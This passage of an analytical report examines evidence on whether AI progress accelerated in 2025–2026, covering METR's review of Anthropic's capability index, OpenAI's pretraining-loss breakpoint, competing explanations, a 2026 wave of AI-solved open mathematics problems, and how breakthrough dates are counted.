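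METR also listed reasons why its estimate could be too high. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary rate look like an acceleration. Scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to the maximum, and results on well-specified tasks may be a poor guide to performance on other work.

The process also had problems. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

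The estimate of AI's contribution is even less certain. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as it stood in October 2026. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used this to calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. If the causes multiply, AI's 80% share of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7, and everything else contributes 2^0.2, or about 1.15.

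METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration of late 2025, so its 80% figure should not be applied to the start of the new trend. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI helped mostly by assisting human researchers, because models could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training. At least one Anthropic employee favoured an explanation other than AI, which is redacted in the published quotation, "My favored interpretation: [redacted non-AI factor]".

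### One doubling for each company

nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic sped up but doubts that coding agents were the reason. On the ordinary ECI, the slope for OpenAI's models roughly doubled in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not change. Anthropic's slope roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company therefore had one doubling, and both series were close to straight before and after it.

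People who look only at the best score from any company can easily misread this pattern. In the invented example below, Company A gains 10 points a year and then 20, and Company B gains 12 and then 24.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 100 | 110 | 130 | 150 | 170 | 190 | 210 | 230 |
| Company B | 100 | 112 | 124 | 136 | 160 | 184 | 208 | 232 |
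| Best score | 100 | 112 | 130 | 150 | 170 | 190 | 210 | 232 |

Company B doubles its pace after year 4, but the best score keeps rising by 20 points a year because Company A still leads. When B takes the lead in year 8, the yearly gain rises to only 22 points that year and 24 in each later year. The two doublings therefore don't make the best score rise four times as fast. This is also a natural explanation for why METR found a lower figure, 1.4, when it included every developer.

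In nostalgebraist's view, Anthropic's break could simply be the speed-up from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving about a year after OpenAI's. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 break, because the agents were too weak then. If the two breaks look alike, it is odd to give them different causes.

This is a good argument against treating the timing as proof that AI caused the acceleration, but it has two weak points. First, Anthropic released a model with a reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so it must have had the method at least eight months before the trend sped up. Such a delay is possible if the early version was small in scale. Second, the 15 points a year that METR measured for Anthropic before October 2025 is about the same as the 14 points a year that Epoch AI found for the best models of any company after reasoning models arrived. If the two scales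 are comparable, Anthropic was already improving at the faster pace and sped up again in late 2025. But Anthropic's index uses a different mix of tests, so the match may be a coincidence.

The redacted data could probably settle this, because METR saw separate measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning. If nostalgebraist is right, most of the extra progress should be in reinforcement learning.

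### Did one large model cause the jump?

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, belonged to a larger class of model than the company's Opus series. Anthropic placed it 5.8 points above the AECI trend through Claude Opus 4.6. That trend had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so the lead was about five months. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above the same trend. The larger model size could have caused a one-time jump even if the company was improving its methods no faster than before.

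Mowshowitz thinks someone could reasonably have argued from the public models alone that scores jumped once at Mythos and the trend otherwise stayed the same. The unreleased models that METR added to the chart rule that out, because their scores kept rising faster than the old rate after the jump.

They do not rule out a step combined with a smaller change in slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had a Claude model redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the scores well. The ratio was 1.69 when the new slope started ten weeks after an early version of Mythos became available, to allow time for the model to affect research. A rough calculation gives a similar ratio. If 5.8 of the 29 points gained in a year came from the jump, the remaining 23 are about 1.5 times the old rate of 15.

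The size of the jump matters for forecasts because Anthropic would have to build a still larger class of model to get another one. If one bigger training run produced the jump, the lasting speed-up may be only 1.2 to 1.5 times, according to an analysis in the publication Scheme that Globaia summarises.

METR's finding about compute is hard to reconcile with this reading. If training compute did not grow faster than before, Mythos could not have been an unusually large step up in compute compared with the whole trend. dprkay suggests that Mythos was instead on the long-run compute trend and the Opus models released around it were below it. The scores give some evidence that the Opus models have been catching up. Excluding Mythos models, the Opus line since late 2025 rises by 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points of the Mythos line. The smaller Opus models can't keep gaining faster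 than the Mythos models for long without overtaking them. Anthropic may have been training the Opus models by distillation from Mythos, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs.

The chart has too few models to show with much confidence which of these shapes is right. dprkay's compromise is a speed-up of about 1.5 times for much of 2026, with METR's doubling only recently. dprkay's other possible explanations include noise and hiring, which two of the 11 researchers quoted by METR mentioned. Indices of this kind may also tend to form straight lines because people write new benchmarks in response to the latest models.

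### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's figures, by contrast, concern pretraining. On 22 November 2026, the company published the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, of 13 models trained since GPT-3.5. It measured them all on the same code from its own codebase, none of which was in the training data.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2 and a loss of 3.0 to a perplexity of 20. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, equivalent to a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

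Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after a breakpoint in February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity improved by about 2% a year before the breakpoint and about 14% a year after it. Nine months at the new rate reduce the loss by 0.12, more than four years at the old rate would. Their fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model. METR now puts the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) from the Swedish news site Techkoll.

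The ratio is large as much because progress was slow in the early years as because it has been fast recently. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5. So OpenAI had reached that level in February 2025, then released smaller models with a higher loss, and some of the improvement in 2026 only returned it to a level it had already reached. A chart of record-setting models alone would show a large step at GPT-4.5, a long pause and then rapid progress beyond GPT-5.5, a pattern that a straight line through every model hides.

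OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may also have distorted the early trend. For example, if the old tokenizer split a word into two tokens with a penalty of 0.5 each and the new one treats it as a single token, a model equally good at predicting the word now gets a penalty of 1.0 on that token, so its average loss doubles. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the figures would understate its progress in 2024 and exaggerate the later acceleration. But the change came almost two years before the breakpoint, so it cannot have caused the steep fall that followed.

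OpenAI acknowledges that the set of code it used is small. Measuring the loss only on code is also a limitation, because adding code to the training data would lower this loss by more than the loss on ordinary prose. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is. The fall since February is large enough that pretraining has very likely improved, but the exact ratio of seven deserves little weight.

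### Why the capability indices did not bend in February

Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index, the MCI, has a break in early 2026, although one might expect OpenAI's finished models to start improving much faster if its base models suddenly did. METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation on 5 December in a research note, a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

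They suggest that a model's benchmark score depends on two things. One is how well the base model predicts text, and the other is how well the finished model uses a long answer, for example by working through a problem and checking the result. Loss captures only the first. The ECI and MCI let models write as much as they need, so they capture both, and OpenAI's progress has not always had the same balance between the two. These invented figures show how the break could disappear:

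| | Points from better prediction | Points from better use of long answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year before the break | 1 | 13 | 14 |
| A year after the break | 7 | 7 | 14 |

The first column grows sevenfold while the total stays the same. Good evidence supports the general idea. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

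The explanation does need a coincidence, though, because gains from long answers had to slow down at about the time that gains from pretraining sped up. That could happen if OpenAI moved staff and computing power from work on long answers to pretraining, or if the easy gains from reinforcement learning were running out. Alternatively, a given drop in loss may add fewer index points than it used to, or nine months of noisy scores may be too few to reveal a moderate break in the trend.

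### Loss at Anthropic and the index at Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its figures partly to persuade other companies to do the same. Pachocki had proposed that each company set limits based on loss and not cross them until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan responded on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve.

Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but METR finds the change less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies tested their models on different data, so the curves can show how each company's loss changed over time but not whose base models are better.

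Kaplan thinks that loss is an excellent tool for research, such as forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. Large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised Anthropic's ECI scores and left the loss almost unchanged. Lorica notes that a limit on loss alone would also give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning.

The two companies' breaks therefore have to be dated as separate events. Anthropic's October 2025 break is in test scores, which include the effects of reinforcement learning, while OpenAI's February 2026 break is in a measure that excludes them. The two companies' loss curves are the most comparable measures, and they show a much weaker acceleration at Anthropic.

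Google DeepMind's figures fit neither pattern. In October 2026 the company reported that its internal capability index had risen steadily, without speeding up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. At the end of November, however, its chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. The two statements may refer to different periods, or the gains may be real but too recent to change the trend.

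### AI assistance, compute or delayed research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports the best-known figure for AI assistance, which is that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

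Kwa (2026) tried to estimate how much a researcher's total output rises when they produce eight times as much code. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model Kwa tried gives a more than twofold gain from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions, and longer or more repetitive code would lower the result. Doubling a researcher's output also does not double the pace of progress, since experiments and training runs still take computing power and time. Google DeepMind's steady index shows that AI can write most of a company's code without an obvious effect on its trend.

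Timing also limits how much of OpenAI's acceleration AI assistance can explain. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months. If the base model behind the February break took that long, OpenAI must have started training it by the autumn of 2025 and settled on its design before that. At that point, most programmers had not yet found agents good enough to take over whole tasks. OpenAI's staff may have had better models than the public, but agents still seem unlikely to have started the break, though they could easily have contributed to later models.

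Compute is a more plausible cause of the acceleration at OpenAI than at Anthropic. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but no outside group has made a similar check at OpenAI. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

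The third explanation combines compute with delay. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Meanwhile, the company made research progress and acquired more computing power, but could not turn either into better base models. In about March 2026 it produced a model known as Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved the technical problems, it could apply the accumulated improvements and train several larger models in quick succession. By gw's estimate, five or six months separated Spud from the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for another large training run.

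gw does not claim that this is certainly true, but considers it the null hypothesis, meaning the ordinary explanation that a more dramatic one has to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out. It accounts well for the flat loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It also predicts that a company that never stalled should have a weaker break, which is what Anthropic's loss curve seems to show. Its main weakness is that the evidence for two years of failure comes from industry reporting and a remark by an executive with a product to promote.

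Delayed research is the most convincing of the three explanations for the start of OpenAI's acceleration. It explains Anthropic's acceleration less well, because Anthropic's loss had been falling all along and the break in its trend is in test scores. A late payoff from reinforcement learning, the step up to Mythos and growing help from AI could each account for part of the doubling at Anthropic. The explanations also overlap, since agents may have helped OpenAI's engineers fix the problems that had delayed its research.

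### Data that would separate the explanations

The next few base models will provide evidence about what caused the acceleration, even if the companies publish nothing else. Since GPT-3.5, OpenAI's loss has fallen by an average of 0.04 to 0.05 a year. If 2026 was a year of catching up, the rate should drop back towards that level once the backlog is used up. If AI assistance is driving the improvement, the rate should stay near 0.156 or rise, because the assistants keep getting better.

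Companies could give an earlier answer by publishing other records:

| Record | More compute | Delayed research | AI-assisted research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of old and new training methods at equal compute | Little change | A large improvement, then a slowdown | An improvement that continues or speeds up |
| When staff found the main improvements | Not relevant | Mostly in 2024 and 2025 | Mostly after agents became useful |
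| Computing power used for each base model | A sharp rise in early 2026 | Possibly a sharp rise | No sharp rise needed |

The second row would be especially useful, because a release date doesn't show how old the ideas in a model are. It would still be imperfect evidence, since AI can speed up testing old ideas as well as discovering new ones. Trials that randomly assign research projects to teams with and without the newest agents would measure AI's contribution more directly, but METR's difficulties with a similar study of programmers suggest that few researchers would agree to work without the agents.

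METR's explanation for the missing break in the indices is easier to test. Someone could give OpenAI's models the same questions and allow only a very short answer, with no room for reasoning. If the explanation is right, those scores should bend upwards in early 2026, when the loss curve also bends. OpenAI could address the doubts about the loss curve itself by recalculating the loss per character instead of per token, on a larger and more varied set of text.

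Some of the most useful records already exist. METR has seen Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, but Anthropic redacted them, saying they could help its competitors.

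## Mathematics in 2026: dating an advance by the problems it solved

In 2026 AI systems solved dozens of open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. An open problem has no published answer for a model to memorise, and mathematicians usually agreed that it was important long before any AI tried it. A solution is therefore unusually clear evidence of an advance. It is harder to tell when the advance happened, because AI companies often used unreleased models on problems they chose themselves, and published many of the solutions in batches.

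### The main results

| Announced | Result | Found with |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Counterexample to the unit distance conjecture | An OpenAI model |
| 19 July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions | Claude Fable 5 |
| 1 August | Ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science | An internal version of OpenAI's Astra |
| 6 October | Results on 372 open problems | An unreleased OpenAI model |
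| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Internal Claude models |
| 23 November | Two proofs that VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic's and OpenAI's models |

The first three dates come from *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). The unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, had been open since 1946. It was one of hundreds of problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős.

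The October release was much larger. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that it contained 722 papers, which fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. One paper proved that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Another proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function have a real part of exactly ½. Nobody had previously proved that the real parts stay below any bound less than 1, but OpenAI's model proved that none is above 7/8.

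Under that result, the number of primes below x can differ from its predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8). The full hypothesis lowers the limit to roughly x^(1/2). For primes below 10¹⁶, the limit falls from about 10¹⁴ to about 10⁸. The proof of the full hypothesis came 45 days after the October release.

VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported the two proofs in a November blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The proofs show that computing a matrix's permanent, unlike its determinant, takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications.

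### 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) is the best attempt to measure the whole wave of solutions. Its title borrows a word from a post that Aaronson wrote the day after the October release. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026. The previous record for a whole year was four, and fewer than 32 were solved from 1992 to 2025 combined. The recent annual rate was therefore 16 times that of the best earlier year and almost 70 times the 1992 to 2025 average.

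Ranking problems by mentions makes it harder to dismiss a problem as unimportant once an AI has solved it. But a problem that stayed open longer had more years to collect mentions than one solved in 1995, which could make earlier decades look less productive than they were. This bias would have to be very large to explain a sixteenfold difference.

The change also looks large by a different ranking, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which combines language models' judgments about which of two problems is more important. Leech and colleagues report that the October release alone contained apparent proofs for 90 of the 500.

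djbinder also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. To disprove a general claim, a model needs only one object that violates it, and it may be able to find that object by trying many candidates. The best-known results of May and July were both counterexamples, so the suspicion was reasonable at the time. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, however, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share in the October release, 78 of 372, or 21%. The wave was therefore not just a product of better searching.

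### Ability, attempts and publication

A count like djbinder's depends on three things: what models are able to solve, which problems someone asks them to solve, and when the results come out. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how these dates can differ, even for one problem. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, published a rough timeline of the work with Claude:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
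| 6 October | First step in Alpöge's timeline |
| About 15 November | Alpöge and Claude complete the argument late on a Sunday night |
| 20 November | Alpöge announces the proof, after discussing it with Anthropic's leadership |
| 21 November | An independent check of the proof finishes without errors |
| 25 November | Anthropic staff and Claude publish a much shorter version |

The last two dates come from Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The original proof had about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and the compact version has about 76,000. People have taken longer to understand the proof, and Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, dated 22 November, still relied on 13 statements it did not prove outright.

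These delays are only days or weeks, so they barely affect a six-month count, but they matter more for individual events. The file for OpenAI's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis is dated 30 September, and the other solutions in the release may also have been ready before 6 October. A chart of publication dates shows hundreds of solutions on one day even if the model found them over several weeks. The count also depends on when the period starts and ends, since the unit distance result of 20 May falls about two weeks outside the six months.

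The number of attempts could have a much larger effect. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and got results on 372, a rate of 9%. If it had tried only 40, the same model would have produced about four results, and few people would have spoken of a turning point. OpenAI probably tried thousands of problems because better models had made attempts cheap. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all the results came from one agent working from one prompt. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000. If failures cost the same as successes, all 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million, which is affordable for a large AI company but not for most mathematics departments.

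OpenAI disclosed a cost for the August results but no failure rate, an omission Willison (2026) noticed on the day of the announcement. In a lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote, Terence Tao made the same objection to most of the evidence on AI and mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not."

### A test with the same problems for every model

Adamczewski and Bloom designed their benchmark to answer that objection. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, selected 68 open conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five models each got one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) solved none.

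A difference of two problems out of 68 would normally be weak evidence. But Adamczewski and Bloom also ran Astra repeatedly, often with larger budgets:

| Problem | Successful attempts by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| #74 | 6 of 6 |
| #126 | 4 of 4 |
| #1 | 2 of 4 |
| #548 | 1 of 3 |
| #571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 other conjectures | 0 of 172 |

Astra solved two of the problems every time, while the other four models solved neither. Its two successes in the main test were therefore not luck, and they reflect a change in ability between models. The extra attempts with the same model raised the total from two to five, but most of the problems remained unsolved, and total spending rose from about $20,000 for the main run to over $220,000.

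The test probably understates what models can do, because a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. It shows that a version of Astra had the ability by the time of the test, in August or September 2026, but not the exact day the ability appeared. The other four models did not show it under the same conditions.

### When mathematicians changed their minds

At the start of 2026 there was little reason to expect such a year. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which introduced a benchmark of open problems in January, predicted that AI would soon solve problems no human had solved. But GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think showed little promise on its first 14 problems, and sometimes gave up once they recognised that a problem was open. AI had already solved a few Erdős problems, but many of these were obscure, and Scientific American noted that models could easily find proofs in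 papers that even experts didn't know.

Mathematicians' opinions changed during the spring and summer. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that many considered the unit distance result the most significant example yet. By 3 August, Quanta Magazine was reporting that many mathematicians saw a phase transition. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told the magazine that AI models were "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

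Bloom's opinion is especially useful evidence because he had publicly criticised the use of Erdős problems to measure AI progress. In September he still thought that many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods. But he called the solution of three famous ones, including unit distance, a "watershed moment". He must have changed his mind between late May and September, before the October release.

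The release surprised even people who had expected something like it. Two days later, Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) began publishing signed reactions. Xiaolei Wu found almost all the major open problems in group theory on OpenAI's list, and had expected this to happen about a year later than it did. Tim Santens had considered the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer discovered that OpenAI's model had used one of his favourite tricks in two unrelated solutions.

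These reactions are better evidence than researchers' memories of BERT and GPT-3, because people wrote them down within days. They are less reliable for dating when the profession as a whole changed its mind, because the site asked for reactions to one announcement, and mathematicians already convinced in May or August had less reason to write. Wu also saw people on social media arguing that the solved problems in their fields were not very important, so some remained unconvinced.

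Mathematicians saw what OpenAI's list meant within hours, whereas the public didn't take notice of language models until ChatGPT, two and a half years after GPT-3. Mathematicians didn't have to try the model or trust a new benchmark, because they already knew the problems and how many people had failed to solve them. But Henry Wilton expected that checking and understanding the papers would take months, and by 10 October OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

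### What benchmarks had shown

Results on tests with known answers hinted at the advance but showed no sign of a sudden break in October. In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In February 2026 they solved more than half of ten research-level questions in the First Proof challenge, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

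The challenge has since continued, with new questions each round. First Proof (2026) reports that OpenAI's model went from five correct answers in the second round to seven in the third, and the best system from seven to nine. The third round took place on 2–5 October, just before the big release. Because the questions change, the scores are only roughly comparable, but they suggest steady improvement.

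General indices moved even less. Lee gives Astra an ECI of 166 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, that four-point difference equals about three and a half months of progress. But Astra set a record of 170 on the version of the index that uses only mathematics benchmarks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, whose problems have known answers. The same model solved 3% of the open Erdős problems. With one score near the maximum and the other near zero, neither test could have measured the whole advance.

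### How steady progress can bring a burst

Solving a problem is all-or-nothing, like getting every digit of a long sum right. A model that improves steadily may therefore solve no open problems for years and then a large number at once, if many are clustered just beyond its ability. There is good reason to expect such a cluster, because mathematicians have already solved most of the problems within their ability, and those still open begin just above it.

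In this invented example, a model's ability rises by five points every six months. There are no open problems below 100, four between 100 and 105, 30 between 105 and 110, and 25 between 110 and 115.

| Half-year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ability | 90 | 95 | 100 | 105 | 110 | 115 |
| New solutions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 30 | 25 |

The model improves just as much in the first half-year as in the fifth, but the number of solutions gives no hint of it.

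Much of the evidence fits this account. First Proof scores rose steadily while the number of solved open problems rose sharply. Astra's results over repeated attempts also look like those of a model at the edge of a cluster. It solved two problems reliably, three only some of the time, and many never.

Steady progress alone probably can't explain the speed of the burst, though. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a rise from 3% to 32% takes about 13 ECI points, or 11 months at 14 points a year, but djbinder's count covers only six months. Open problems may be closer together in difficulty than benchmark tasks, but at least three other things could also have made the burst sharper.

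One is the growth in the number of attempts. Another is that progress may not have been steady, since OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in February 2026. The third is that solutions help produce other solutions. The October proof about equations with fractional solutions depends on two other new results from the same release, and four papers in the release cite the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge recognised that one of OpenAI's arguments used a simpler form of the method behind the full proof. Problems that depend on each other tend to be solved around the same time, even if the models improve no faster.

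Researchers could separate these causes by giving older models the problems that newer ones have solved, with the same budget and literature. If the older models succeed, the burst came largely from people deciding to try. If they fail but come closer with each generation, that supports the threshold account. The test will get harder to run over time, because the published solutions will enter the training data of every later model.

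## How far apart the breakthroughs were

Going by public release, the transformer, GPT-3, ChatGPT, reasoning models, coding agents and AI's first major mathematical result of 2026 came 35, 30, 21, 14 and 6 months apart. These shrinking gaps are weak evidence that breakthroughs are arriving faster, because adding BERT to the series breaks the pattern, and so does using other kinds of dates.

### The same advances under different dates

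The table also includes the accelerations that METR found in data from Anthropic and OpenAI. Sudden jumps in test scores don't have separate rows because each came with a particular model. For example, the jump in three-digit addition came with GPT-3. The dates for specialists are approximate.

| Advance | Public release | Specialists accept it | Breakpoint | Breakpoint published | Type of change |
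|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | From October 2018 | None | – | New method |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Mid-2020 (early testers) or December 2022 (much of the field) | None | – | Much larger model |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | December 2022 | None | – | New use |
| Reasoning models | September 2024 | By spring 2025 | April to October 2024 | December 2025 | Level shift, probably with a slope change |
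| Anthropic's acceleration | No single release | September to November 2026 | October 2025 | November 2026 | Slope change, perhaps with a level shift |
| Coding agents | November 2025 | By March 2026 | None of their own | – | Use that became practical |
| OpenAI's pretraining | No single release | November 2026 | February 2026 | November 2026 | Slope change |
| Mathematics | May 2026 | By August 2026 | None | – | Threshold crossed |

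The first three advances have no breakpoint, mainly because there is too little data. Epoch AI extended its index back to December 2021 but warns that scores before 2023 are very uncertain. Spring 2025 is a cautious date for reasoning models, because the AI researcher Jack Morris was already counting them among four big breakthroughs by then, in an essay now available from Freethink as *There are no new ideas in AI*.

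The gaps, in months, depend on whose recognition counts:

| Gap | By release | By early testers' recognition | By the wider field's recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer to GPT-3 | 35 | 20 | 50 |
| GPT-3 to ChatGPT | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| ChatGPT to reasoning models | 21 | 28 | 28 |
| Reasoning models to coding agents | 14 | 11 | 11 |
| Coding agents to mathematics | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The gaps between breakthroughs shrink at every step only when measured by release date. Much of the field came to accept GPT-3 and ChatGPT at the same moment, so by date of acceptance there is no gap between them, and the gap before them is more than four years. The last two gaps are short in every column, but their exact lengths are uncertain. If coding agents date from Claude Opus 4.6 and the mathematical advance from OpenAI's October release, those gaps become 17 and 8 months.

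The breakpoints give only two gaps between breakthroughs. Anthropic's acceleration began 12 to 18 months after the acceleration around reasoning models, and the trend in OpenAI's loss changed four months after that. Outsiders learned of the last two breakpoints within three weeks of each other, when METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026 and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham published their analysis of OpenAI's loss on 24 November.

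Using a different date for a breakthrough can also reverse the order. OpenAI's loss began to fall faster three months before the first major mathematical result, but outsiders learned of this six months after the result. Reasoning models have the same problem on a smaller scale. A contributor to *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the start of METR's faster trend to February or March 2024, half a year before o1-preview, and points out that the trend includes several models without reasoning. Epoch AI uses METR's data to date the start to October 2024, a month after o1-preview.

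Using internal dates could change the gaps further. If the system that Reuters reported on in November 2023 was an early reasoning model, it came 12 months after ChatGPT instead of 21, and the next gap grows from 14 months to 24. The gaps would then be 35, 30, 12, 24 and 6 months. However, a fair comparison would need internal dates for every advance, which companies have not published.

The choice of advances matters as much as the choice of dates:

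| Advances counted | Months between releases |
|---|---|
| The original six | 35, 30, 21, 14, 6 |
| The six and BERT | 16, 19, 30, 21, 14, 6 |
| The six without ChatGPT | 35, 51, 14, 6 |

There is a good case for each change. BERT convinced more specialists than the transformer paper did, and ChatGPT was only a modest technical step.

The number of accelerations also depends on whether they are counted by company or across the industry. As nostalgebraist points out, OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace once, so the gap of about a year between the two doublings doesn't show how often a single company speeds up. Combined growth can accelerate even when no company's growth does. Todd found that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing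 three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and the total sped up because Anthropic's share of it was rising.

### Published lists and what they leave out

Other people's lists of breakthroughs show shrinking gaps over a much longer period. The blogger Scott Alexander published one in May 2026, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* on Astral Codex Ten. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) has a more elaborate scheme, which uses terms from geology and divides the history of AI into eras and the current era into shorter epochs.

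| List | Dates | Years between them |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander, Astral Codex Ten | 1950s, 1967, 2010, 2017, 2022, 2024 | about 12, 43, 7, 5, 2 |
| Morris, Freethink | 2012, 2017, 2022, 2024 | 5, 5, 2 |
| Baciak and colleagues, eras | 1956, 1986, 2012, 2017 | 30, 26, 5 |
| Baciak and colleagues, events since 2017 | June 2020, November 2022, September 2024, January 2025 | 3 (from 2017), 2.4, 1.8, 0.3 |

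All three lists include the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. The writers all knew the same popular history, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. They differ on when deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) took off. Alexander says 2010, while the others choose 2012, when a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest. Choosing 2012 instead of 2010 shortens the gap before the transformer from seven years to five.

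A bigger problem is that the entries are not of equal size. Baciak and colleagues acknowledge this by using both eras and epochs, which are by definition smaller divisions. If only eras count, the gaps are 30, 26 and 5 years, followed by more than nine years without a new era. Their last event, the release of DeepSeek-R1, is included partly because it reduced stock-market values by $589 billion, although R1 never had the best score on the ECI.

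Alexander argues that advances get harder to find but that fields also gain researchers, and that these effects usually keep the time between advances about constant. Yet the gaps between advances on his own list fall from 43 years to two. Either AI is an exception, perhaps because its research workforce has grown so quickly, or the recent entries are smaller advances than the earlier ones.

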